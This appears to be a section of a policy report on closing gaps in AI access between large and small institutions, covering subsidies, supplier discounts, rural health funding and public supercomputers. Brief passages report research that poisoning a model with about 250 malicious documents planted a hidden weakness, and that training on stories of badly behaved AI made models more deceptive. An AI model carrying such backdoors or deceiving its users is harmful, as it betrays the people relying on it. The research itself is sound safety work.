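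Some of what early users build should survive a change of model. Clean records and software links to them remain useful whichever company supplies the AI, and a nurse who has learned to distrust confident but unsupported answers can apply that skill to the next model. A latecomer can hire the nurse or copy a redesigned procedure, and a supplier may sell it the software links, but local data are harder to replace. A large hospital can test every new model on its past cases, while a small one may need years to collect enough cases.

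## Subsidies, discounts and rules on who gets access

Governments and suppliers can make AI cheaper for small institutions, help them use it, or change the rules on who gets access. Two older US programmes provide evidence on the effects of subsidies. One used public money to pay for hospitals' electronic records, and the other for schools' internet connections.

### Electronic health records after HITECH

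The HITECH Act of 2009 offered US hospitals and doctors extra payments if they adopted certified electronic health records and used them for purposes such as ordering and reporting. The payments totaled tens of billions of dollars. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the results in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, using a survey that about half of US hospitals answered each year from 2008 to 2023, except 2019.

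The share of hospitals with a basic electronic record, not counting doctors' notes, rose from 13% in 2008 to 94% in 2020. Rural hospitals trailed urban ones by 9.0 percentage points in 2008 and 7.4 in 2020. That works out to about 17% of urban and 8% of rural hospitals in 2008, and 97% and 90% in 2020, so the urban share fell from about 2.1 times the rural share to 1.1 times. By 2023, 99% of rural hospitals and nearly 100% of urban ones had a certified system.

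More advanced records spread less evenly. The gap in adoption of comprehensive records, which have more functions, grew from almost nothing in 2008 to 25 points in 2016 and was still at least 15 points in 2020. Hospitals in the most rural areas were about 18 points behind metropolitan ones in 2014 and more than 30 points behind by 2018–2020.

A gap in percentage points can grow even when the lag stays the same, but here the lag seems to have grown too. Among hospitals of similar size, region and ownership, the odds of having a basic or comprehensive record were multiplied each year by a factor 5% to 8% smaller in rural areas than in urban ones. If urban hospitals' odds rose by 65% in a year, for example, rural hospitals' odds rose by about 53%. Rural hospitals therefore took longer and longer to reach each level that urban hospitals had reached. Small European firms, by contrast, trailed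 large ones by a constant lag on the S-shaped curve that describes the spread of AI among them.

In 2023, 71% of urban hospitals and 46% of rural ones could report disease cases to health authorities directly from their records. Yan and colleagues found that nearly every hospital let patients view their records online that year, but 90% of metropolitan hospitals used records received electronically from other providers, compared with 72% of rural ones. The gap between rural and urban hospitals narrowed for eight of the 16 advanced functions that Anzalone and colleagues tracked and widened for the other eight.

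The gap had therefore almost disappeared for certified systems, which the payments rewarded, but not for functions that take skilled staff to set up and maintain. Anzalone and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals ineligible for the payments, so they could not measure how much of the growth the payments caused. They conclude that paying only for certified systems is unlikely to close the gap in advanced use.

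### Internet connections in schools

Since 1998 the US E-Rate programme has paid between 20% and 90% of the cost of connecting schools to the internet, giving the largest discounts to schools with the most poor pupils. A $10,000 connection costs the poorest schools $1,000 and the richest $8,000. The programme could originally spend up to $2.25 billion a year.

In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (2006), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied every public school in California from 1996 to 2000. By 2000, the schools had about 66% more classrooms with internet access than they would have had without the subsidy. Urban schools and those with many Black and Hispanic pupils responded most to the lower price, and rural schools responded much less. Goolsbee and Guryan found no clear effect on test scores.

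They measured scores within a few years of the first payments, when the internet offered pupils less than it does now, so they could have missed later benefits. But the result is what one would expect if price kept schools from connecting and something else, such as teachers' training, limited what pupils learned. An AI subsidy that copied E-Rate's sliding scale could narrow the gap in access between rich and poor institutions without changing their results.

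### Discounts for governments, universities and charities

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, agreed with OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* lists the annual price as $1 per agency, compared with an earlier contracted price of $191 per user. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million a year at the earlier price. Anthropic and Google made similar offers.

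FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI reported just over a million users across federal, state and local government, so many of the people who could use ChatGPT probably did not. GSA estimates that its AI agreements saved $1.4 billion. If GSA calculated this from suppliers' normal prices, the estimate overstates the savings at agencies that would not have paid those prices. Neither the orders nor the savings measure whether agencies served the public better.

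Under the next round of deals, governments pay for what they use. GSA announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments can buy OpenAI's models at half the usual price per token for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum order. State or local governments own about a third of the rural hospitals in Anzalone and colleagues' data, so the discount could help some of them, but the announcement does not mention hospitals. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40% discount on Claude models for federal agencies, also with no minimum purchase.

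Universities and charities have also received discounts. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of a university version of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $22 per person a year, a price a small college buying alone would struggle to negotiate. Later that year Anthropic announced discounts of up to 75% for non-profits.

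A flat percentage discount makes AI affordable to more institutions but doesn't change the ratio between what large and small ones pay. It also doesn't lower the cost of complements. The small hospital in the earlier example would spend more on checking an AI agent's work than on tokens, so a 40% discount on tokens would cut its total cost by only 12%.

### Dependence after the discount ends

A cheap introductory price can cost an institution more later if its staff come to rely on the product. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, argues that the $1 deals bind agencies more through habit than technical barriers. Staff keep their projects and routines in one system and find it painful to move them. FedScoop quotes her as writing that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Federal purchasing rules also warn against prices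 set below cost to win a customer.

Suppose a rival supplier charges $40,000 a year, and switching to it would cost a hospital $30,000 for retraining staff and rebuilding software links. Over a two-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $55,000 a year before switching saves the hospital money. The hospital can reduce this risk by fixing the renewal price before it starts using the service, and by keeping its test cases and instructions in a form that works with any model.

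When the federal deals were renewed, agencies lost the $1 price but still got 40% or 50% off, a milder outcome than Tillipman's warning might suggest. But the US government employs millions of people and can choose among several suppliers, so it has much more bargaining power than a rural hospital whose similar introductory deal ends. Public ownership of a service does not guarantee a lasting low price either. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's own AI platform, USAi, was free until it began charging agencies in September 2026.

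### The Rural Health Transformation Program

The largest current source of public money for AI in small US hospitals is the Rural Health Transformation Program, a broad fund that Congress created in July 2025 to soften the effect of Medicaid cuts in the same law. It gives states a total of $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025) lists AI for clinical and administrative work, cybersecurity, telehealth and technical training among the permitted uses. Kim and Sandalow's *Federal Policy Priorities To Strengthen Rural Health* (2026) reports that all 50 states plan to spend some of the money on technology.

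The fund's money is only loosely tied to need. Half of it goes to the states in equal shares, or $100 million per state each year. From that half, a state with 100,000 rural residents gets $1,000 for each of them, while a state with four million gets $25. Another quarter depends on measures of need, and the rest on states' plans and policies. The Presidential Fitness Test was one of the policies that counted towards the second-year awards, according to *Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation* (2026) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the fund.

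In that second year, twelve states received less than $100 per rural resident and eight received more than $500, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026). Before the first awards, the health researcher Paula Chatterjee compared the likely funding per rural resident with states' needs. Tradeoffs (2026) quotes her as saying that the money was not going to the states with the highest rural death rates, the largest expected Medicaid cuts or the greatest losses of hospital beds.

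Within each state, small hospitals compete for the money with larger organisations, because states may pay technology companies, universities and urban hospitals if the work benefits rural residents. Maine's first application listed four contracts worth more than $16 million over five years for one company, Gainwell Technologies. By the time of CBS News' report, the state had federal approval for only the first year of its spending, which included a $250,000 contract with the company. A group of senators worried that small providers would lose out to larger ones. It is hard to check whether this has happened, because CMS had not published states' final plans by July 2026, and states varied in how much they disclosed about who received the money. *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards* (Tribble, 2026) reports that 18 Democrats in Congress complained in November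 of an "alarming lack of public transparency".

States mostly want AI for routine work such as notes, billing codes and referrals, but some plan tools that suggest diagnoses. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* found that many applications promised to track only how widely providers adopted AI. Vermont asks organisations that receive AI note-taking software to report how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut will record how often AI monitoring devices raise accurate alerts, and Texas will require figures on cost savings. CMS has no reporting rules specific to AI. If most states count only adoption, the fund could, like HITECH, leave providers with systems they don't use well, and there may be little data to show it.

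States must also spend the last of the fund by September 2032. CMS does not want them to use it for permanent running costs, but AI bills and the salary of someone to check the results are running costs. KFF estimates that the law will reduce federal Medicaid spending in rural areas by $137 billion over ten years, nearly three times the size of the fund, and that almost two-thirds of the national cuts will come after 2030. A hospital that starts an AI service with a grant in 2027 may therefore have to start paying for it itself just as its other income falls. By contrast, the extra Medicare payments that help critical access hospitals run scanners continue for as long as the hospital qualifies.

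AI may not save hospitals enough money to cover its cost. Phillip Mues, who manages technology at a rural hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told KFF Health News that AI note-taking had reduced burnout among clinicians there. But Mues doubted that AI could save enough money to rescue hospitals at risk of closing.

### Shared technical help

Small hospitals can also share the people who choose, install and check AI tools. The US government supported similar sharing for electronic records in 2010, when it began funding Regional Extension Centers to help small and rural practices select a system, train staff and protect patients' data. By 2014, 89% of the practices that took part had adopted at least part of an electronic record, compared with 58% of those that did not, according to Gulamali and colleagues. Practices that sought help were probably already more interested in electronic records,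 so the centres' effect may be well below the 31-point difference.

The government funded 14 telehealth resource centres and separately committed $16.25 million over five years to two telehealth centres of excellence. The share of doctors whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. Gulamali and colleagues partly credit the centres, but the pandemic and the change in Medicare's payment rules could account for most of the rise.

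A pilot now offers similar help with AI. Since 2024 the Health AI Partnership, which Gulamali and colleagues run with charitable funding, has supported four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site chose its own project, such as note-taking software or a tool from its records supplier. Experts from better-equipped organisations teach good practice in monthly sessions and hold office hours for individual questions. As of October 2025 the programme had not published the results of its independent evaluation. Its five sites are also very few in a country with about 6,200 hospitals.

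Several states are using the rural health fund to create groups that vet, select or monitor AI tools for rural providers. Jordan Everson, who studies hospitals' use of AI at Georgetown University, told KFF Health News that rural organisations run a high risk of signing contracts they will regret. A shared group can spread the cost of avoiding such contracts across many hospitals. If a specialist who costs $150,000 a year serves 30 hospitals, each pays $5,000.

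Sharing also helps with the shortage of data. Twenty hospitals with 50 sepsis cases a year each can pool 1,000 cases and measure a tool's detection rate far more precisely than any could alone. But if the tool worked well at 19 hospitals and failed at one, the combined rate would hide the failure, so each hospital still needs someone to watch for problems locally.

Gulamali and colleagues want this help to come before any law requires hospitals to test AI locally. If every hospital had to validate a tool before using it, those without analysts couldn't use AI, which would widen the gap in access. Waiving the test for them would expose their patients to unchecked tools. Paying a shared group to do the testing avoids both problems, as long as each hospital has staff who can act on the results.

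### The security case for restriction

Money does not help an institution if the supplier refuses it access. Suppliers have strong reasons to limit how many organisations can use models that find and exploit software flaws, because each additional organisation brings more staff who might misuse the model and more accounts that criminals might steal. Some attackers were already using illicitly resold access to AI models in the autumn of 2026.

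Small hospitals may have the most to lose from a leak. If attackers obtained a much stronger model, a hospital that is slow to install security updates would suffer before a bank with its own security team did. Giving defenders the model a few months before anyone else lets software makers fix flaws that a small hospital could never find itself. Granting access too freely is also harder to correct than withholding it too long, because a supplier can admit a cautious applicant next month but cannot undo an attack or take back what a thief has learned from the model.

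The argument for restricting a model is stronger the further the model exceeds what attackers already have. There was little reason to restrict Fable 5 on the task that led to its withdrawal, because less capable models could do it too. The argument is also stronger for restricting dangerous functions than for withholding help with ordinary paperwork.

### Rules that keep the safeguards

A supplier can make access fairer by changing how it chooses among applicants who pass its security checks, or by helping more applicants pass. The easiest change is to publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions and give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic already publishes the levels and main terms of its cyber verification programme, so the White House's trusted-partner scheme, which confused even large companies, would benefit more from this change. Publishing requirements such as phishing-resistant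 logins doesn't weaken them, although a supplier would still need to keep secret the signs it uses to spot fraudulent applicants. Small hospitals that cannot afford to meet the requirements would still fail the checks, though they would get a clearer explanation of why.

Suppliers could also reserve places for small institutions, but each reserved place may displace an organisation whose work protects more people. The company that makes a records system for 500 small hospitals can repair a flaw for all of them, while one of those hospitals can mainly protect itself. It therefore makes more sense to reserve early places for the makers of software that small hospitals use, and places for the hospitals themselves once the programme expands. If more qualified hospitals apply than there are places, a lottery would be fair. It would also help researchers test for compounding by comparing the hospitals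 that won places with those that did not.

A third option is to admit one well-secured organisation that works on behalf of many small ones. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of leaking that access, independently of the others.

| Who has access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 large partners | 39% |
| The same partners and 50 small hospitals | 63% |
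| The same partners and one provider that serves all 50 hospitals | 40% |

(The figures are invented.)

The shared provider gives the small hospitals most of the benefit for very little extra risk. If small hospitals are more likely than large partners to leak access, the provider's advantage is even greater. But the provider would be an attractive target, and one break-in could expose all 50 hospitals. It could also become a monopoly that the hospitals cannot leave. A state could pay for the provider from the rural health fund, since cybersecurity is a permitted use, but the supplier's terms would have to allow the provider to work on behalf of other organizations.

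### Public release before a model builds its successor

Patel's proposal concerns the gap between AI companies and everyone else. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days of that period. Companies could still test the model before release and add filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

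The rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos to build its successor until 7 September 2026, counting from the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, or until 26 September if the 19 days when Fable was off the market did not count. Patel expects the rule to give the public and governments earlier warning of what AI can do, expose problems while there is time to fix them and prevent one company from gaining extreme power.

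Patel answers the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release by arguing that a company which cannot control a model well enough for the public should not trust it to build the next one, where a hidden flaw could do far more damage. On this view, a company must solve all the problems that stand in the way of public release, and others too, before letting the model work on its successor.

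This reply is strong if the danger is that the model itself pursues harmful aims, but weaker if the danger comes from users. A model that reliably follows instructions may be fairly safe with a few hundred supervised researchers but dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom will look for ways around its filters. A company could then have good reason to withhold the model from the public but not from its own staff. Regulators could let an independent evaluator grant exemptions in such cases, though companies would press for them whenever release was inconvenient.

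The rule would also need to define public release. Without a definition, a company could comply by selling a few thousand tokens a day at a price nobody would pay. Even a well-written rule would do little to narrow the gap between rich and poor hospitals, because both would get the model on the same day.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Gap it addresses | Evidence so far | Cost | Main way it fails |
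|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for adopting a technology (HITECH) | Access and basic use | Certified records nearly universal, but rural hospitals still behind in advanced use | Tens of billions of dollars | Rewards having a system more than using it well |
| Larger subsidies for poorer institutions (E-Rate) | Access | About 66% more connected classrooms, no clear gain in test scores | Originally up to $2.25 billion a year | Pays for the connection but not for better teaching |
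| Suppliers' discounts | Access | Available to about 3.4 million US government staff, effect on services unmeasured | Low at first, higher at renewal | Buyer becomes dependent before the price rises |
| Rural Health Transformation Program | Access and use | Too early to judge | $50 billion for all purposes | Money poorly matched to need, and temporary |
| Shared technical help | Use | 89% adoption of records with help and 58% without, but practices chose whether to take part | $16.25 million over five years for two telehealth centres | Too small, or ends with its grant |
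| Published criteria | Access | Untested | Very low | Small institutions still cannot meet them |
| Reserved places | Access | Untested | Places lost to other defenders | Displaces organisations that protect more people |
| Shared service providers | Access and use | Untested for restricted models | One security team for many institutions | A single break-in harms every client |
| Public release before a model builds its successor | Access, between laboratories and customers | Untested | Slower development and some added risk of misuse | Token release, or too many exemptions |

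States could use the rural health fund to test whether technical help is worth more than cheaper software. A state with 40 interested hospitals could give all of them the same AI tool and choose 20 by lottery to receive help with installing and checking it. The state could then record the tool's errors and patients' results for several years to learn how much the help improved outcomes and whether the benefit grew, held steady or faded after the help ended.

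## Publicly funded computing for research and public institutions

A university with discounted access to a commercial model can ask it questions but cannot retrain it or examine how it works inside. Researchers who want to do either need AI chips, and few universities have many. Some governments therefore fund public compute, which is computing power that researchers and public institutions get free or below cost. Most programmes allocate it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models.

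### Work that a subscription does not cover

In July 2025 Britain switched on Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects that have used it. Some involve training models from scratch. A group at University College London is building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, because most commercial models centre on American English. Geodesic Research trained models on invented news and fiction about AI, and found that stories about badly behaved AI made the models more deceptive while stories about well-behaved AI made them less so. A customer cannot run that experiment on a commercial model, because the supplier has already chosen the training data.

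Other teams modify existing models. Researchers at Manchester retrained Nvidia's weather model, Earth-2, to map British air pollution in squares two to three kilometres wide instead of 50 kilometres.

Confidential data are another reason to use a public machine. King's College London used NHS patients' data to train a system that helps pathologists look for cancer, and the data never left the country. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its records in the same way. Researchers also need a model's parameters to trace how it reaches an answer, and suppliers of closed models don't release them.

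### The shortage in universities

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The table shows how long five Isambard-AI projects would take on four GPUs of the same speed running nonstop.

| Project | GPU hours | Time on four GPUs |
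|---|---|---|
| British air pollution model | 384 | 4 days |
| More than 600 financial forecasting models | 50,000 | 17 months |
| Recognising human actions in video | 180,000 | 5 years |
| Models for British languages | Over 500,000 | Over 14 years |
| Dementia diagnosis from blood samples | 1,000,000 | 29 years |

A typical group could have done the first project without a supercomputer, and a patient one the second. The others were out of reach.

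In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from a university.

Universities also differ in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer report that, across 57 US computing departments that grant doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while it barely changed at the 10th and 25th. The relative gap widened sharply, but with so few departments, a handful of very large grants could account for much of the increase. Among leading research universities, median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal programme for places that win little research money, and $14.9 million elsewhere.

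### From application to use

British researchers can get a medium-sized allocation through the Innovator route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* sets out the rules for a round in which UKRI, the national research funder, offered two million GPU hours:

1. A new user first tests the project on a smaller award. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, equivalent to between four and five GPUs running nonstop.
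2. The researcher applies for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours, to use over six months, and justifies the amount. The leader of an academic project must be a lecturer or hold an equivalent post.
3. UKRI checks that the applicant is eligible and that the project fits the programme.
4. Applicants review about five of one another's proposals. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline.
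5. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. It serves the top tier first and then draws lots in the middle tier until the hours run out.
6. The winners log in and start work. Those who skipped the smaller award spend the first month showing that their project can use the machine. The government may pause anyone's access for urgent national work.

Winners receive no money, so they must already have people who can prepare the data and write the code.

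The US process has been simpler. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that researchers who submitted a request by the 15th of a month would typically get a decision by the end of the following month. It set no upper limit on requests.

### Three programmes in late 2026

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States mostly connects researchers with machines that others own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That is $7 million a year, and GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence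 Research Resource* notes that none of it pays for research or new machines. NAIRR's computing capacity therefore still depends on its partners and other federal budgets.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns its computing capacity. The government has pledged more than £1 billion to make it 20 times larger by 2030. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is setting up 19 AI Factories, which offer small firms and start-ups computing time and technical support.

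| | NAIRR | AIRR | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Federal and university machines, and resources from over 25 private partners | Isambard-AI (5,448 GPUs), Dawn (1,024) and the newer Zenith | 12 supercomputers bought so far |
| Who can apply | US researchers and educators | British researchers, smaller firms and public bodies | Scientists, public bodies and firms |
| Use so far | About 900 teams in two and a half years | About 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI in its first year | Open to users anywhere in Europe |
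| Size of awards | No fixed limit in 2024 | From 10,000 GPU hours or less to 1.4 million | For firms, up to 50,000 GPU hours on the fast route and more on the large one |
| Signs of shortage | GPU scarcity limits new and experienced users | Every call for Isambard-AI oversubscribed | High demand can restrict parts of some machines |

The figures for scientific access to EuroHPC come from EuroHPC JU's access rules (2026), and those for firms come from Bayern Innovativ. Government Technology describes the scarcity of computing at NAIRR. The UK government offered up to 1.4 million hours per project in a call with a total budget of eight million hours, which would cover 160 projects of the minimum size but only five of the maximum.

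*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that an official evaluation found AIRR had enough capacity at first, but warned that demand was starting to press against it. The University of Bristol reported that every call was oversubscribed. Both can be true, because each call offers only part of a machine. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran nonstop, so a call offering two million is about 4% of that.

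It is hard to tell how much of Britain's need the programme meets. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing. Technopolis puts current demand for AI at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, and Isambard-AI's full capacity is little more than 0.1% of that, so the 15% cannot be a share of this demand. It may instead reflect who answered the survey, since users of national facilities were probably overrepresented. Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031, which would be about a thirtyfold increase, while the government expands AIRR twentyfold.

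### A public supercomputer and the largest private data centre

Electrical power is a rough way to compare machines with different chips. The British technology department (DSIT)'s *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes a planned £750 million AI supercomputer that would need up to 10 megawatts in early 2028, and 20 to 30 when complete in the financial year 2029/30. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

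Colossus 2 is already 32 times as large as the British system would be at 30 megawatts, and 47 times as large as it would be at 20. The true difference is probably somewhat greater, because Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 covers only the computing equipment, while the British figure appears to cover the whole data centre.

Suppose a company uses all of Colossus 2 for 90 days to train a model. With equally efficient chips, the finished British system at 30 megawatts would need almost eight years to do the same training. If its newer chips did four times as much work per megawatt, it would need about two years, and nobody else could use it during that time. Britain could not keep up with the leading companies in training general-purpose models with this system, even if it gave the whole machine to one university.

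A thirtieth of Colossus 2 is still enough for hundreds of groups to adapt open-weight models, analyse confidential data or train specialised models. Research on how training works doesn't always require the largest models. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study how outsiders might plant a hidden weakness in a model through its training data. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one, and the model's size made little difference.

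Public supercomputers also fall behind quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A single purchase shortens the lag for only a few years, like the one-off gift to a slow hospital in the Skinner and Staiger model.

### Who receives the computing time

Well-equipped universities use most of the public compute in the United States. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the top category for research activity, made up about 71% of users of national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities are a small minority of the more than 2,000 institutions served by ACCESS, the programme that now allocates time on these systems. But they employ many of the researchers who need computing, so dividing it equally between institutions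 would make little sense.

These figures imply that an R1 user received only about 20% more time than a user elsewhere. The main imbalance is in who becomes a user. Researchers elsewhere may apply less often, or reviewers may reject more of their requests. Advice could encourage more of them to apply, since newcomers to NAIRR often don't know which machine to try. Because the figures combine ten years, they do not show whether R1 universities' share was growing.

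Allen and Taufer describe how the gap could compound. A well-funded university can offer equipment, time away from teaching and staff who help with proposals. These make it easier to win awards, which then pay for more of this support. Allen and Taufer present this as something to investigate, but evidence from the Dutch grant competition showed that winning one award can help a researcher win the next.

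In Britain, the small first award and the trial month let a newcomer qualify without a record of large projects, but UKRI sets no limit on applications from one organisation. If a large university submits 20 proposals and a small one submits two, and each proposal has a 25% chance of success, the large university would win five awards on average, while the small one would have a 56% chance of winning none. The large university's relative advantage would grow over time only if experience with the machine made its later proposals more successful.

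How quickly a firm applies can matter as much as the merit of its proposal. A European call for proposals from small firms reached its limit of 250 in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. Experts then judged those proposals, but firms that needed a week to write one had missed the call.

When funding ends, outsiders may be the first to lose access. Eight universities in northern England shared a supercomputer called Bede until its funding ran out in July 2026. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that six of them now keep it running. Each gets a sixth of the machine instead of an eighth, and external users no longer get an allocation. Even within the six universities, demand for the newest chips exceeds supply, although the older ones have spare capacity.

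### Whether access raises output

About two-fifths of AIRR users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These self-reports don't show what the same people would have achieved without AIRR or whether poorer universities gained more. A companion report's central estimate is a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. That estimate is for the country as a whole, so even if it is right, most of the benefit could go to institutions that were already ahead.

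UKRI's draw could provide stronger evidence because chance helps decide which middle-tier proposals get computing time. Researchers could compare the later papers and awards of winners and losers, separately for richer and poorer universities. A round of two million GPU hours supports only 13 to 40 projects, so they would need to combine several rounds.

### Buying credits instead

For many researchers, credits for a commercial model would be more useful than time on a supercomputer. Technopolis found that research involving AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. A historian who wanted a model to transcribe 10,000 letters, each needing 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would pay $560 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. The smallest Innovator award is 50,000 GPU hours, worth about £47,000 if Isambard-AI's £225 million covers five years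 of nonstop use.

Credits also provide access to frontier models, which public machines cannot run because the models' developers keep the parameters secret. A funder can give out credits in small amounts without building anything. But a supplier can change or withdraw a model during a study, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and its filters may block legitimate work in biology. Credits also don't help teams that need to control what a model learns.

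NAIRR already combines AI credits and computing time, since its partners include AI companies as well as supercomputing centres. A funder could do the same by giving credits to those who apply AI and computing time to those who build or study it.

Neither form of support is useful until the researcher's own institution permits it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics model access or computing time, six of them run by AI companies. Seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda had won a workspace for 25 people, but the university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda requested the review, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. This is one case, and the delay may be unusual. A university with an established review process might have approved the same award much sooner, so equal awards can still lead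 to unequal use. Lavinda recommends that programmes record how many recipients start using their awards and how long they take to start. If programmes also recorded the type of institution, they could see which types leave awards unused.
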